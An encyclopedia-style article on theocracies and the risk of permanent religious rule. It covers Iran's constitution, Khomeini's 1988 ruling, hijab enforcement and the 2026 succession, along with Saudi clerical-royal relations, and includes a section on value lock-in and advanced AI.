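# Theocratic regimes, scripture-based values and the risk of permanent religious rule

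## What theocracy and value lock-in mean

A theocracy is a state in which clerics rule, or hold a veto over law, on religious grounds. The historian Josephus coined the word in the first century AD to describe the Jewish form of government under the law of Moses, in which he considered God the sovereign. Iran, Vatican City and Afghanistan under the Taliban are current examples. A larger group of states declare religious law their highest law without putting clerics in charge.

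Such states raise three questions about the long-term future. Are values that come from a sacred text harder to revise than the values of other governments? Would they be easier to make permanent, especially for a government with advanced artificial intelligence? And how would they affect everyone, including unbelievers, if one such state controlled the whole world? Answering these questions requires distinguishing the text from the rules people draw from it. Clergy and governments have often changed the rules they base on the Quran and the Bible, even though the wording of both books has hardly changed in more than a thousand years.

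### Who rules, and under what law

In a theocracy, religious office carries political power. Iran's highest office belongs to a senior Islamic jurist, the pope is head of state of Vatican City, and the Taliban's emir is a religious scholar who governs by decree. Saudi Arabia is instead a religious-law state, one that declares religious law to be its highest law, whoever governs. Its Basic Law of 1992 names the Quran and the Sunnah (the example Muhammad set) as the constitution, but a royal family rules and the king appoints the senior clerics. A state can be both, as Iran is. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, is harder to classify because its leader commanded an army and took the title of caliph, or successor to Muhammad, but also claimed a scholar's learning.

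An official religion by itself is much weaker than theocracy. Hirschl's *Theocracy* gives the established churches of England and Norway as examples and describes their special status as largely ceremonial. A British statute that contradicts Anglican teaching is still law.

Political scientist Ran Hirschl uses the term "constitutional theocracy" for a state with a single official religion, whose constitution makes that religion a main source of legislation and forbids laws that infringe it. Religious courts or councils work beside the civil ones. The state also keeps ordinary features of modern constitutions, including a formal separation of political and religious authority and judges who can review what the religious courts do. In *Constitutional Theocracy*, Hirschl (2010) estimated that about one billion people lived in countries or provinces with key elements of this system. Iran fits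 the label awkwardly. Hirschl calls it the paradigm case, but he also writes that political figures, not religious leaders, hold power in a constitutional theocracy, and Iran's supreme leader is a cleric.

Hirschl argues that secularists and moderates act rationally when they take religious disputes to constitutional courts, because judges can soften a radical religious claim without openly rejecting it. He calls this a gamble, and Egypt shows why. In 1980 Egypt amended Article 2 of its constitution to make the principles of Islamic law the principal source of legislation. The Supreme Constitutional Court, whose members the government appointed, interpreted the article moderately. In 2012 President Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood introduced a constitution that kept Article 2 but added another article defining those principles in the technical terms of the Islamic legal tradition.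 This threatened the court's freedom to define them. The 2014 constitution dropped the added article and again kept Article 2, so the dispute was over who had the authority to interpret it.

### Clauses that void un-Islamic law

Article 2 is what lawyers call an Islamic supremacy clause. The strongest kind, the repugnancy clause, voids any law contrary to Islam. A milder kind makes Islam or Islamic law "a" or "the" main source of legislation. Ahmed and Ginsburg (2014), in *Constitutional Islamization and Human Rights*, searched a database of the world's constitutions since 1789 for both kinds. They found repugnancy clauses in sixteen constitutional texts from six countries, and clauses of either kind in thirty-eight constitutions from nineteen countries. Ahmed and Abbasi (2023), in *Constitutional Islamization and Islamic Supremacy Clauses*, found that almost half of all Muslim countries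 have such a clause.

The first Islamic repugnancy clause appeared in Iran in 1907, in a supplement to the country's new constitution. Under it, laws "must never to all ages be contrary to the sacred precepts of Islam", and a council of clerics would check them. Iranian governments ignored the council for most of the next seven decades. The drafters borrowed much of the rest of the constitution from Belgian, French and Ottoman models, none of which had a similar clause. Ahmed and Ginsburg think the idea probably came from British India. Colonial judges there and elsewhere applied Hindu, Muslim and customary law to local people, but refused any rule that offended British ideas of natural justice. The Iranian clause kept this structure but made Islam the standard. The evidence for this origin is circumstantial, though a statistical pattern fits it. Among Muslim-majority countries, former British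 colonies were more likely to adopt a repugnancy clause, and no former French colony had adopted one.

Once a country has such a clause, it tends to keep it. Ahmed and Ginsburg name only two countries that let one lapse, Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of 1979 and the Comoros, although their own list of constitutions also shows Somalia without a clause in 1979 and with one again in 2004. This persistence is weaker evidence than it may seem that religious law is unusually hard to remove, because drafters copy old clauses of every kind into new texts, and Ahmed and Ginsburg regard such persistence as a general feature of constitutions.

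The clause alone also doesn't settle how religious the law will be. Pakistan's 1962 constitution said that no law should be repugnant to Islam, but the same article barred anyone from challenging a law in court on that ground. Under Pakistan's later constitution, litigants challenged the charging of interest and legislation meant to establish Islamic law in part of the country, and the Supreme Court blocked a frontier province's attempt to enforce Islamic morality.

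Ahmed and Ginsburg's most surprising result is that when countries added a supremacy clause to an existing constitutional tradition, they also gained about twenty rights on average, out of a list of 117. The explanation they favour is a bargain between religious parties and liberals. Neither side trusts the other or knows who will govern next, so one takes the clause as insurance and the other takes the rights. Ahmed and Ginsburg acknowledge that these are rights on paper, and Iran's 1979 constitution contains forty-five of them. Emon points out in *The limits of constitutionalism in the Muslim world* that a constitution may guarantee freedom of religion and also forbid any law that violates sharia, so the worth of the guarantee depends on what someone takes sharia to include.

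### The terms of Islamic law

Jurists decide what sharia includes. Their first source is the Quran, which Muslims hold to be God's word as Muhammad received it between about 610 and 632. The second is the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Scholars collected these reports over the following centuries and graded them by the reliability of the people who had passed them on. A jurist can therefore challenge a rule by disputing the report behind it, without questioning the Quran.

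Sunni and Shia Muslims divided over who should lead after Muhammad died. Sunnis, the large majority, accept the caliphs who succeeded him. Shia hold that leadership belonged to Ali, his cousin and son-in-law, and then to a line of Ali's descendants, the imams. The two branches use different hadith collections. Sunni jurists mostly follow one of four schools of law and have no common leader. The main Shia branch, which is Iran's state religion, teaches that the twelfth imam has been in hiding since the ninth century. In his absence, its believers look to a ranked body of senior jurists.

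Muslims regard sharia as God's law, and fiqh is the body of rules that human jurists derive from it. Jurists can err, so fiqh can in principle be corrected, while sharia cannot. Constitutions may invoke either one. Syria's 1950 constitution made fiqh the chief source of legislation, while Article 2 of Egypt's constitution refers to the principles of sharia, a looser phrase that gives courts more freedom to interpret it.

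Ijtihad is a jurist's independent reasoning from the sources to a rule. A fatwa is a qualified jurist's opinion on a point of law. It binds no court unless the state gives it that force, and another jurist may publish the opposite opinion. By contrast, most classical Sunni theorists held that once the qualified jurists of an age had reached consensus on a rule, their successors could not reopen it. But the theorists argued for centuries about whose agreement counted and how anyone could establish that a consensus existed, so many supposedly closed questions remained partly open.

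Abrogation is the doctrine that a later revelation can replace a rule in an earlier one. One verse of the Quran tells believers not to pray while drunk; a later verse tells them to avoid wine altogether, and jurists treat the later verse as the law. Since revelation ended with Muhammad, the doctrine explains changes within the text but does not let later rulers repeal its rules. Maslaha, or public interest, comes closer to giving them that power, because jurists accept it as a ground for making or suspending a rule. They often cite Umar, the second caliph, who according to tradition stopped amputating the hands of thieves during a famine.

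A dispute in Kuwait shows how much a fixed text leaves open to interpretation. The Quran tells believing women to draw their coverings over their chests (24:31). After 1979, Iran's rulers legally required every woman in the country to cover her hair, and defenders of that requirement rely on this verse, among others. Kuwait's constitution makes Islamic law a main source of legislation, and opponents of women lawmakers who wore no headscarf used that provision to try to keep them out of parliament. The Constitutional Court refused because, according to Ahmed and Ginsburg, it found that Islamic law was not unified enough on headscarves to support such an order.

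### Value lock-in

The worry that a religious order might last forever belongs to a wider debate about value lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the term in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defining it as an event that causes one value system, or a set of them, to persist for an extremely long time. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. He argues that writing gave ideas the power to influence societies for thousands of years, and that AI could extend this to millions. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that writing also greatly increased the number and variety of ideas. The history of the Quran supports both points, since copyists preserved its wording for fourteen centuries while jurists wrote a great many commentaries that contradict one another.

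*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a more exact definition of global value lock-in. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Before lock-in, powerful actors might still come to adopt many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. To count as lock-in, this must last for at least millions of years, though not necessarily until the end of civilisation, and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

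This definition is based on how probable change is, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's wording because it is often unclear who has the option of changing what, especially if the beings in charge are made so as not to want the change. The same difficulty arises under religious government, where a council of jurists may have full legal power to lift a prohibition but believe that doing so would be a sin. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill makes a similar point about rulers who could alter a society but never will. He now finds "lock-in" an awkward word, though he calls the 2023 definition the best he knows.

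As its three authors admit, this definition of lock-in does not distinguish a society that makes its first guess about values permanent from one that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind. A devout government would naturally claim to be the second kind.

People also use the term far more loosely. In the explanatory video *What is value lock-in?*, A Happier World (2022) counts Christianity and Islam as examples and notes that the Bible and the Quran are still bestsellers. Neither religion meets the stricter definition, because powerful actors today hold many other values and could adopt new ones.

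In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) raises a different objection, that MacAskill conflates two processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any departure from them. In the second, nobody takes over, and decentralised competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson adds that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal.

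A faith might come to guide most of humanity through conversion and large families, with no government imposing it. That would greatly change the world's values, but it would not be religious rule. The danger peculiar to theocracies and religious-law states is Hanson's takeover, after which a dominant power enforces the values that guide the long-term future and people can change them barely or not at all. No religious state has come near this. It is worth taking seriously because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could enforce a code without depending on officials who die or change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list reverence for a particular religion among the goals that such a system could preserve.

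### Four questions for any religious state

How close a state comes to permanent religious rule depends partly on what is fixed and who interprets it. What is fixed may be a scripture, a clause in a constitution, or only a decree whose author calls it God's law, and these have lasted for very different lengths of time. A court, a king, a ranked clergy or a single emir may each interpret the same verse, so removing a rule may take a majority of judges in one country and the interpreter's death in another.

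The third question is whether and how a rule has changed in practice. The record of what an authority once punished and later allowed is better evidence than its official doctrine, because an authority that reverses itself has every reason to claim that the text always meant the new rule. The last question is what authority the state or church claims over outsiders. A church that binds only its own members, or a government that claims no power beyond its borders, leaves other people outside its rule. But a caliph who claims the obedience of all Muslims and the right to subdue everyone else intends to leave nobody outside his.

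## Iran: unamendable clauses and a jurist who can override religious law

Iran's constitution makes parts of religious rule unamendable, but it also creates offices that can set religious rules aside. Voters approved it in 1979, after a revolution overthrew the shah, and approved a major revision in 1989.

The central idea of Iran's constitution is the guardianship of the jurist (velayat-e faqih), the doctrine of the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, that a senior Islamic jurist should rule the state. Earlier Shia jurists had mostly claimed narrower authority, for example over religious endowments and the property of orphans. In lectures in 1970, Khomeini argued that while the twelfth imam is in hiding, a qualified jurist has the same power to govern as the imam would. Many senior clerics never accepted this, but Article 5 of the constitution makes it law for as long as the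 imam stays hidden.

### What the constitution fixes

Article 4 of Iran's constitution, as translated in Constitute Project's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)*, requires all civil, penal, financial, military and other laws to conform to Islam, and the requirement also covers the constitution's own articles. A right granted elsewhere in the document, such as press freedom in Article 24, therefore extends only as far as the clerics who apply Article 4 allow.

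Those clerics sit on the Guardian Council, which Articles 91 to 99 describe. The Leader, Iran's highest official, chooses six Islamic jurists for it. Parliament elects six lawyers from a list that the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints, draws up. Parliament must send the council every law it passes, and the council has ten days to object, or twenty if it asks for more time. Only the six clerics vote on whether a law agrees with Islam, so four of them can block it. All twelve members vote on whether it agrees with the constitution. The council also interprets the constitution, by a three-quarters majority, and supervises national elections, a power it has used to disqualify large numbers of candidates.

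Under Articles 107 to 112, an elected body of clerics, the Assembly of Experts, chooses the Leader and may dismiss him if he becomes incapable or turns out to lack the qualifications. He commands the armed forces, declares war and peace, and appoints the heads of the judiciary and state broadcasting. He also appoints the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the army, whose constitutional task is to guard the revolution. The Assembly formally supervises him, but the Guardian Council's clerics, whom he selects, decide who may run for it. In 2024 they barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had been a member of the Assembly for more than twenty years.

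Article 177, the last in the constitution, sets out how to amend it. The Leader starts the process with an edict that specifies the changes. A special council, which includes the whole Guardian Council and ten people the Leader picks, then works on them. The Leader must approve the result before it goes to a referendum. The article ends with an entrenchment clause, which lists things that may never be amended. These include the Islamic character of the state, the Islamic basis of all its laws, the Leader's authority and the official religion, Twelver Shia Islam. Article 12 also calls the official religion "eternally immutable".

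But the entrenchment clause also protects the democratic character of the government and the use of referendums. If most Iranians wanted to abolish the Leader's office, two protected principles would conflict, and the Guardian Council would decide between them.

When Khomeini returned from exile in February 1979, he argued that an earlier generation had no right to decide for its descendants, even if it had freely chosen the monarchy. Opponents of the Islamic Republic have since used the same argument against his own constitution.

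Iran's history also gives reason to doubt that such clauses can last on their own. The 1907 clause against un-Islamic laws was supposed to hold for all ages, but the revolutionaries discarded the constitution that contained it. Their own constitution of 1979 had no amendment procedure. Khomeini ordered a revision anyway in 1989, which added Article 177, and appointed twenty of the twenty-five people who drafted it. Since then, the Leader's control over every stage before the referendum has probably protected religious rule more than the word "unalterable" has.

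The constitution leaves the content of Islamic law much more open. Article 2 bases the republic on God's exclusive right to legislate, but also on "continuous ijtihad", or independent reasoning, by qualified jurists. Article 12 allows Sunnis to follow their own schools of law in marriage and inheritance. The constitution therefore entrenches the principle that law must be Islamic and the offices that apply it, but very few particular rules of fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence).

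### A labour bill and the ruling of January 1988

In the 1980s parliament tried to redistribute land, control foreign trade and protect workers. The Guardian Council rejected many of these laws because they interfered with property and contracts that Islamic law protects. As a first, limited remedy, Khomeini allowed parliament in 1981 to override an ordinary religious rule if a majority declared this necessary. He later raised the threshold to two-thirds. The council continued to object.

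The dispute came to a head over a labour bill that parliament passed in late 1987 and the Guardian Council rejected. Many jurists regarded employment as a private contract of hire, whose terms the worker and the employer should settle themselves. The labour minister therefore asked Khomeini whether the state could impose terms on employers who used public services, and in December Khomeini agreed it could. Iran Data Portal's *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei on the Limits of the Valiye Faqih's Authority* collects the exchanges that followed. When the Guardian Council asked him to clarify, Khomeini replied that the government could charge a price wherever people used its resources, with or without Islamic conditions.

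On 1 January 1988 Iran's president, the cleric Ali Khamenei, used a Friday sermon to try to calm the dispute over what the state could require of employers. He said the state could fairly require employers who use its electricity, roads and ports to treat workers better in return, but only within the accepted framework of Islamic law. He dismissed as a rumour the idea that Khomeini would let the government override established rules on contracts such as sharecropping.

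Khomeini rebuked Khamenei five days later in a public letter, reproduced in full in Iran Data Portal's *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988). If the government could act only within those rules, Khomeini wrote, it could not conscript soldiers, collect customs duties, control prices or take a house to build a road. He argued that government is a branch of the absolute authority God gave Muhammad, so it takes precedence over prayer, fasting and the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. In his view, the state may close a mosque, or demolish one that stands in the way of a road. It may also cancel contracts with its own people, even those valid under sharia, if they harm the country or Islam. Even if the rumour about sharecropping were true, he wrote, that too would be within the government's authority.

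Khomeini called government a "primary" law of Islam and prayer a "secondary" one. Shia jurists usually call prayer a primary duty and use "secondary" for exceptional rules that apply in an emergency, but Khomeini's Persian word for prayer and the other duties is closer to "derivative". By placing government above these duties, he let the state override them without showing that there was an emergency. It needed only to judge that a practice was against maslaha, the public interest.

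The headline of a Los Angeles Times report from that month, *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran*, was misleading, because Khomeini did not alter the Quran or deny that it commands prayer and pilgrimage. The newspaper also quoted him as claiming that government could stop any religious law if it felt this was correct. But in both of Iran Data Portal's translations, the government may prevent a practice only while it conflicts with the interests of Islam, and may suspend the hajj only temporarily. This limit is weak, since the government judges what those interests are and when the conflict has ended. The hajj was also a topical example, because more than 400 people had died in Mecca the previous July when Saudi security forces clashed with Iranian pilgrims. Iran stayed away from the pilgrimage for the next three years.

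In February 1988 Khomeini created the Expediency Council to settle disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council. After further rounds of objection, the labour bill went to the Expediency Council, which decided the disputed articles and approved the law in November 1990. The law still governs employment in Iran. Article 112 of the constitution now makes this procedure permanent. If the Guardian Council rejects a bill and parliament will not satisfy its objections, the Expediency Council meets on the Leader's order and decides. The Leader appoints all members of the Expediency Council.

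The Expediency Council has sometimes changed a religious rule that the Guardian Council would not. Courts used to award less compensation for the killing of a Christian, Jew or Zoroastrian than for that of a Muslim, as traditional fiqh required. The Expediency Council approved equal compensation in 2003. The change left out Baha'is, whose religion Iran does not recognise, and compensation for a woman of any faith was still half that for a man. In the same year parliament voted to join the UN convention against discrimination towards women, but the Guardian Council rejected the bill and it stalled at the Expediency Council.

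### A Leader without the highest religious rank

The 1989 revision changed who could exercise these powers. The highest rank of Shia jurist is the marja, or source of emulation. Several scholars can hold it at once, and believers choose which one to follow. Scholars have traditionally reached the rank through gradual recognition by their peers and followers, not state appointment. The 1979 constitution required the Leader to have the standing of a marja.

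Khomeini's designated successor, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, met this requirement, but Khomeini removed him in March 1989 after he protested against the 1988 execution of thousands of political prisoners. Few other scholars of that rank supported the guardianship of the jurist. In April, Khomeini ordered the revision of the constitution and wrote that he had never thought the requirement necessary. Under Article 109, the Leader now needs only enough learning to give religious opinions in the various fields of law, along with justice, piety and political ability. The revision also added the word "absolute" to the description of the Leader's authority in Article 57.

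Khomeini died on 3 June 1989. The next day the Assembly of Experts chose as his successor President Ali Khamenei, a middle-ranking cleric whom Khomeini had rebuked. Voters did not approve the new constitution until late July, so Khamenei lacked the clerical rank that the constitution still required when the Assembly elected him.

Together, the 1988 ruling and the 1989 revision made particular religious rules easier to change, but only for the Leader. He can send a dispute to a council of his own appointees and get around a prohibition that four clerics would have upheld. He can also use the same power to refuse any change. A woman who objects to a dress rule, or a jurist who thinks it rests on a misreading of the Quran, gained no new way to challenge it.

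Setting aside religious law does not always make people freer. Sharia had traditionally given jurists a standard for judging rulers, including rules that protected people's property and contracts. Under Khomeini's ruling, the government may override those protections too. Dropping the requirement that the Leader be a marja had a similar effect. A marja has his own followers and income, and Montazeri had shown that such a man might oppose the government. A Leader with less religious standing depends more on the institutions that put him in office.

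### Rules that changed

Khomeini and his successors also changed rules through ordinary religious rulings, without invoking the state's overriding authority. After the revolution, the authorities banned chess because jurists classed it as an instrument of gambling. In 1988 Khomeini ruled that people could play it without bets if it was no longer used for gambling. He kept the ban on gambling instruments and changed only the judgement about whether chess was one. A cleric objected that the traditional reports forbade the game. Khomeini answered that, on such a reading, modern civilisation would have to disappear and people would have to live in huts. Ali al-Sistani, the most widely followed marja in Iraq, still forbids chess even without a bet.

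Jurists can permit practices that scripture does not address, as Iran's policy on sex reassignment shows. Khomeini found no prohibition on the surgery in the religious sources and allowed it in a legal manual he wrote in the 1960s. In the mid-1980s a transgender woman, Maryam Khatoon Molkara, obtained a ruling from him permitting her operation. Iran came to allow the surgery officially and to let people change their legal sex afterwards. But sex between men can still carry the death penalty, and some gay Iranians have described pressure to have operations they did not want. The ruling allowed people to move between the categories of male and female, but the state kept both categories and the rules attached to them.

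The government reversed itself more than once on family planning. The revolutionaries let the shah's birth control programme lapse, and officials welcomed a growing population during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. By the end of the war, they feared that the country couldn't feed, school or employ so many people. Khomeini had already held that contraception was permissible, so the government could restart the programme without a new doctrine. Clinics provided free contraceptives, and a 1993 law withdrew some benefits from families after the third child. Iranian women had more than six children each on average in the mid-1980s and around two by about 2000.

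Ali Khamenei later decided that the policy of discouraging births had gone on too long, and in 2012 he called its continuation a mistake for which he shared the blame. In 2021 parliament and the Guardian Council approved a law that ended free contraception in public clinics, restricted sterilisation and made abortion harder to obtain. The state had gone from encouraging births to discouraging them and back again within about forty years, under the same scripture.

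These cases show that Iran's clerics can revise rules quickly when they want to, but they are weaker evidence that the system can correct moral errors. The Quran has no verse on chess or surgery, and population policy changed when the government's needs changed. Compulsory hijab is a harder test, because the state has accepted great harm to defend it against opposition from a large part of the population.

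### The fight over compulsory hijab

Women's clothing was a political issue in Iran long before the Islamic Republic. In 1936 the shah banned the veil, and police pulled veils off women in the street. In March 1979 Khomeini called for women in government offices to cover their hair. Thousands of women marched in protest, and officials temporarily backed down. The government imposed the rule in its own offices in 1980, and in 1983 parliament extended it to all women in public, with a penalty of up to 74 lashes. Later legislation replaced the lashes with a short prison term or a fine.

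The verse on women's coverings prescribes no earthly punishment for a woman who leaves her hair uncovered. Jurists class such penalties as discretionary, which means the ruler may set or reduce them. A government could therefore stop punishing women while still teaching that God requires the headscarf. Some Iranian clerics have argued for roughly this, but in 2023 Ali Khamenei called going without hijab both religiously and politically forbidden. The political reason probably explains much of the state's persistence in enforcing the headscarf. It is the most visible sign that the Islamic Republic controls public life, and the country's leaders have had reason to fear that giving way on it would encourage further demands.

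In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, 22, died after the morality police arrested her over her clothing. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Many women stopped covering their hair. The government responded with a bill on "hijab and chastity", which parliament made much longer and harsher. In September 2023 members voted to let the law run for a three-year trial under Article 85, which allows a committee to pass a temporary law without a full debate in the chamber.

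The Guardian Council returned the text several times before approving it in September 2024. It had more than seventy articles, imposed heavy fines, travel bans and, for some offences, long prison terms, and relied partly on cameras to identify women. Parliament's speaker planned to publish it in December, which would have brought it into force. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had criticised forcible enforcement in his election campaign, objected that it would create unrest. The Supreme National Security Council then asked parliament to hold it back. The following May the speaker confirmed that the security council had told him not to publish it, and a year after the planned date it was still unpublished.

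The president chairs this council of senior officials and military commanders, which Article 176 created in 1989. The Leader must confirm its decisions, so Ali Khamenei presumably accepted the delay. His consent did not change doctrine, and the council did not reinterpret the verse. Parliament had passed the law and six clerics had found it Islamic, but officials concerned with public order judged it too dangerous to enforce. The older penalties remained law. During 2025 many women in Tehran and other cities went out with their hair uncovered, and the authorities closed some cafés and shops that served them. No procedure in the constitution had allowed women to make the rule hard to enforce, but they did so by disobeying it in large numbers.

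### The succession of 2026

US and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, at the start of a war with Iran. The Assembly of Experts named his son Mojtaba as Leader on 8 March. According to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Mojtaba had the backing of the Revolutionary Guards but lacked religious credentials. He had never held government office but had helped run his father's office. AFP, in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, gave his rank as hojatoleslam, the middle level of the clergy, and reported that his appointment came with the higher title of ayatollah.

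The choice of the Leader's son was awkward for a republic that had overthrown a hereditary monarchy. In September an Iranian official denied that the elder Khamenei had recommended his son, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Heidari*.

A strike had wounded the new Leader, and he stayed out of sight. Iranians had neither seen nor heard him by late August (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war*), and no new photograph or recording had appeared by early December. Article 111 allows a three-man council to take over if illness temporarily prevents the Leader from serving, but officials have maintained that he is making decisions. By June he had issued about a dozen written messages, and Pezeshkian and a senior general had reported meeting him. The Iran specialist Farzan Sabet thought the Leader probably oversaw the general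 direction of policy, with help from his office (Space War, *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*).

Other accounts describe a wider circle of decision-makers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had led decision-making since the killing, and that Mojtaba's own power was unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *How will Mojtaba Khamenei hold onto power in a post-war Iran?* relayed an Emirati news site's argument that his legal authority was worthless unless the Guards' commanders submitted to it. The site and the newspaper are both from countries hostile to the Iranian government, and outsiders can't observe who decides what in Tehran. But the choice of officeholders supports these accounts. A former Guards commander, Mohsen Rezaei, is secretary of the Supreme National Security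 Council, and has recently placed conservatives in charge of matters such as energy and food security. With the Leader out of view, the public cannot tell whether he confirms the council's decisions himself or someone else does so in his name.

The government has gone to some trouble to raise Mojtaba's religious rank, though that rank might matter little if the Guards now hold most of the power. On 2 December 2026 the board of the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential body in the city where most of Iran's senior clerics study and teach, declared him a marja. Stephen N R (2026) points out in *Unseen for nine months* that the same society had done this for his father in 1994. Mojtaba waited less than nine months for the title, compared with his father's five years.

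In 2026 the board gave three grounds for recognising him as a marja: his studies under senior scholars, more than 25 years of teaching advanced courses, and his selection as Leader. The third ground reverses the order set by the original 1979 constitution, which required a jurist to have the standing of a marja before he could become Leader.

The timing may have helped, because two of the most senior scholars in Qom had died that autumn. The state television channel Press TV reported the first death in *Grand Ayatollah Shobeiri Zanjani passes away at age of 98* (2026) and Mojtaba's November tribute to the second scholar in *Leader hails deceased Grand Ayatollah Vahid Khorasani as pillar of seminary education* (2026). The two scholars' followers had to consider whom to follow next. The title also brings money, since Shia believers pay a religious tax called khums through the marja they follow.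 An Iranian news agency soon published a receipt for such a payment with a seal attributed to Mojtaba.

Supporters presented the recognition as broad. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'da en az 25 din alimi Mücteba Hamaney'i taklit mercii olarak tanıdı* (2026) counted at least 25 clerics on 1 December, including members of the Assembly of Experts that had elected Mojtaba Khamenei. NEWSru.co.il's *Десятки шиитских богословов признали Моджтабу Хаменеи высшим духовным авторитетом* (2026) put the number at 41 five days later.

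At least one name on the first list was false. Hasan Javaheri, who teaches advanced law in the Shia seminary city of Najaf, Iraq, called the report of his endorsement a pure lie in Gooya News' *«دروغ محض است»* (2026). He said people had asked for his support and he had refused. In his view, the Assembly of Experts had made Mojtaba the Leader under Iran's constitution, but this did not make him a marja. Javaheri did not consider Mojtaba qualified even for ijtihad, though he thought Mojtaba might become so if he kept studying and teaching.

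The campaign for recognition suggests that the people who run Iran still think they need clerical approval as well as armed force. But they seem to be supplying much of that approval themselves, through institutions that depend on the state. Clerics still hold a legal veto over every bill, which is enough to make Iran a theocracy, but it is much less certain that they could use it against the Guards. Javaheri was able to contradict the government from Iraq, but when Montazeri questioned the elder Khamenei's religious qualifications from Qom in 1997, he spent the next five years under house arrest.

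## Saudi Arabia: a monarchy that reversed clerical rules

Saudi Arabia's kings are not clerics, but they appoint and pay the senior clergy, and the country has no equivalent of Iran's Guardian Council. Since 1960 the kings have lifted several prohibitions that leading clerics had defended as Islamic. They kept the Quran as the country's constitution throughout, so the kingdom is a good test of how far scripture itself keeps a religious rule in place.

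### The bargain between dynasty and clergy

In 1744, by the traditional date, Muhammad ibn Saud, emir of the small town of Diriyah, allied with the preacher Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab. The preacher taught that many Muslims had fallen into idolatry by venerating tombs and holy men, and that they had to return to the Quran and the Prophet's example. The emir protected him and fought for his cause. In return, the preacher gave the emir's conquests a religious purpose and taught believers to obey their ruler. Outsiders call the movement Wahhabism, a name its followers reject because they consider their beliefs simply correct Islam. An Egyptian army destroyed the first Saudi state in 1818, but the alliance survived, and the preacher's descendants, the Al al-Sheikh family, still hold high religious office.

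The dynasty became the stronger partner in the twentieth century. Abdulaziz ibn Saud, the founder of the present kingdom, conquered much of Arabia with the help of the Ikhwan, zealous tribal fighters. When they defied his orders to stop raiding his neighbours, he crushed them in 1929 with the support of leading clerics. Oil money later paid for a large religious bureaucracy. Yasmine Farouk and Nathan Brown, in the Saudi chapter of Wehrey's *Islamic Institutions in Arab States* (2021), describe how this gave Wahhabi scholars great influence over courts and schools but also turned them into civil servants. Their doctrine also discouraged resistance by teaching them to advise a Muslim ruler privately and support him in public.

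King Fahd set out the monarchy's powers in Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992). Article 7 places the Quran and the Sunnah, the kingdom's declared constitution, above the Basic Law and every other law. Under Article 48, courts apply sharia and any state laws that do not conflict with the Quran or the Sunnah. The Basic Law creates no council of clerics to decide whether a conflict exists. Article 44 makes the king the final authority over the judicial, executive and regulatory branches, and under Article 70 he issues and amends laws by royal decree. He can amend the Basic Law in the same way. It has no entrenchment clause, although Article 82 protects Article 7 even during an emergency.

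Official fatwas come from the Council of Senior Scholars, which King Faisal created in 1971, and from a smaller permanent committee drawn from it. The king appoints and dismisses the council's members. He also chooses the grand mufti, the country's highest cleric. In October 2025 King Salman gave the post to Saleh al-Fawzan, a strict conservative aged 90. According to Farouk and Brown, the council's first task under its regulations is to advise the ruler when he asks, and its second is to offer advice he has not requested.

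The king can overrule the clergy by decree. In 2009 King Abdullah dismissed a council member, Saad al-Shethri, after he criticised a new university where men and women studied together. But kings have often preferred to negotiate. Raihan Ismail, a scholar of contemporary Islam, notes in *Saudi Salafi Clerics under MBS* (2023) that Abdullah's government spent weeks winning clerical support before it sent women athletes to the 2012 Olympics. She argues that the clergy were never merely an instrument of the state, because they drew on their own tradition to justify the changes they accepted.

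### Reversals in both directions

The government opened its first state schools for girls in 1960, against the objections of many clerics. Men from the conservative town of Buraidah travelled to the capital, Riyadh, to protest. Crown Prince Faisal went ahead but did not force parents to send their daughters. The government also gave clerics control of girls' education, which they kept until 2002, when a fire at a girls' school in Mecca killed fifteen pupils. Saudi newspapers reported that the religious police had hindered the rescue because some girls had not covered themselves. The government then moved girls' schools to the Ministry of Education.

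Television followed in 1965. Faisal, by then king, reassured some of its religious opponents by promising broadcasts of the Quran. One of his nephews led an attack on the new station, and police shot him dead. Ten years later the nephew's brother assassinated the king.

These reforms did not continue steadily. On 20 November 1979 several hundred armed men under Juhayman al-Utaybi seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca and held it for two weeks. They accused the royal family of corruption and of abandoning Islam, and some had earlier smashed female mannequins in shop windows. Because Islamic law forbids fighting in the sanctuary, King Khalid asked senior scholars for a fatwa allowing his troops to attack, and they gave it.

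Khalid executed the surviving rebels but then moved much closer to their view of how Saudis should live. He gave clerics more influence over education and sidelined liberal intellectuals, while the religious police expanded quickly. Cinemas closed, and restrictions on women tightened. The monarchy also spent more on religious teaching abroad. In Farouk and Brown's account, religious leaders now seemed to hold a veto over some areas of public policy. The king kept his authority over them but used it to protect the dynasty's religious reputation.

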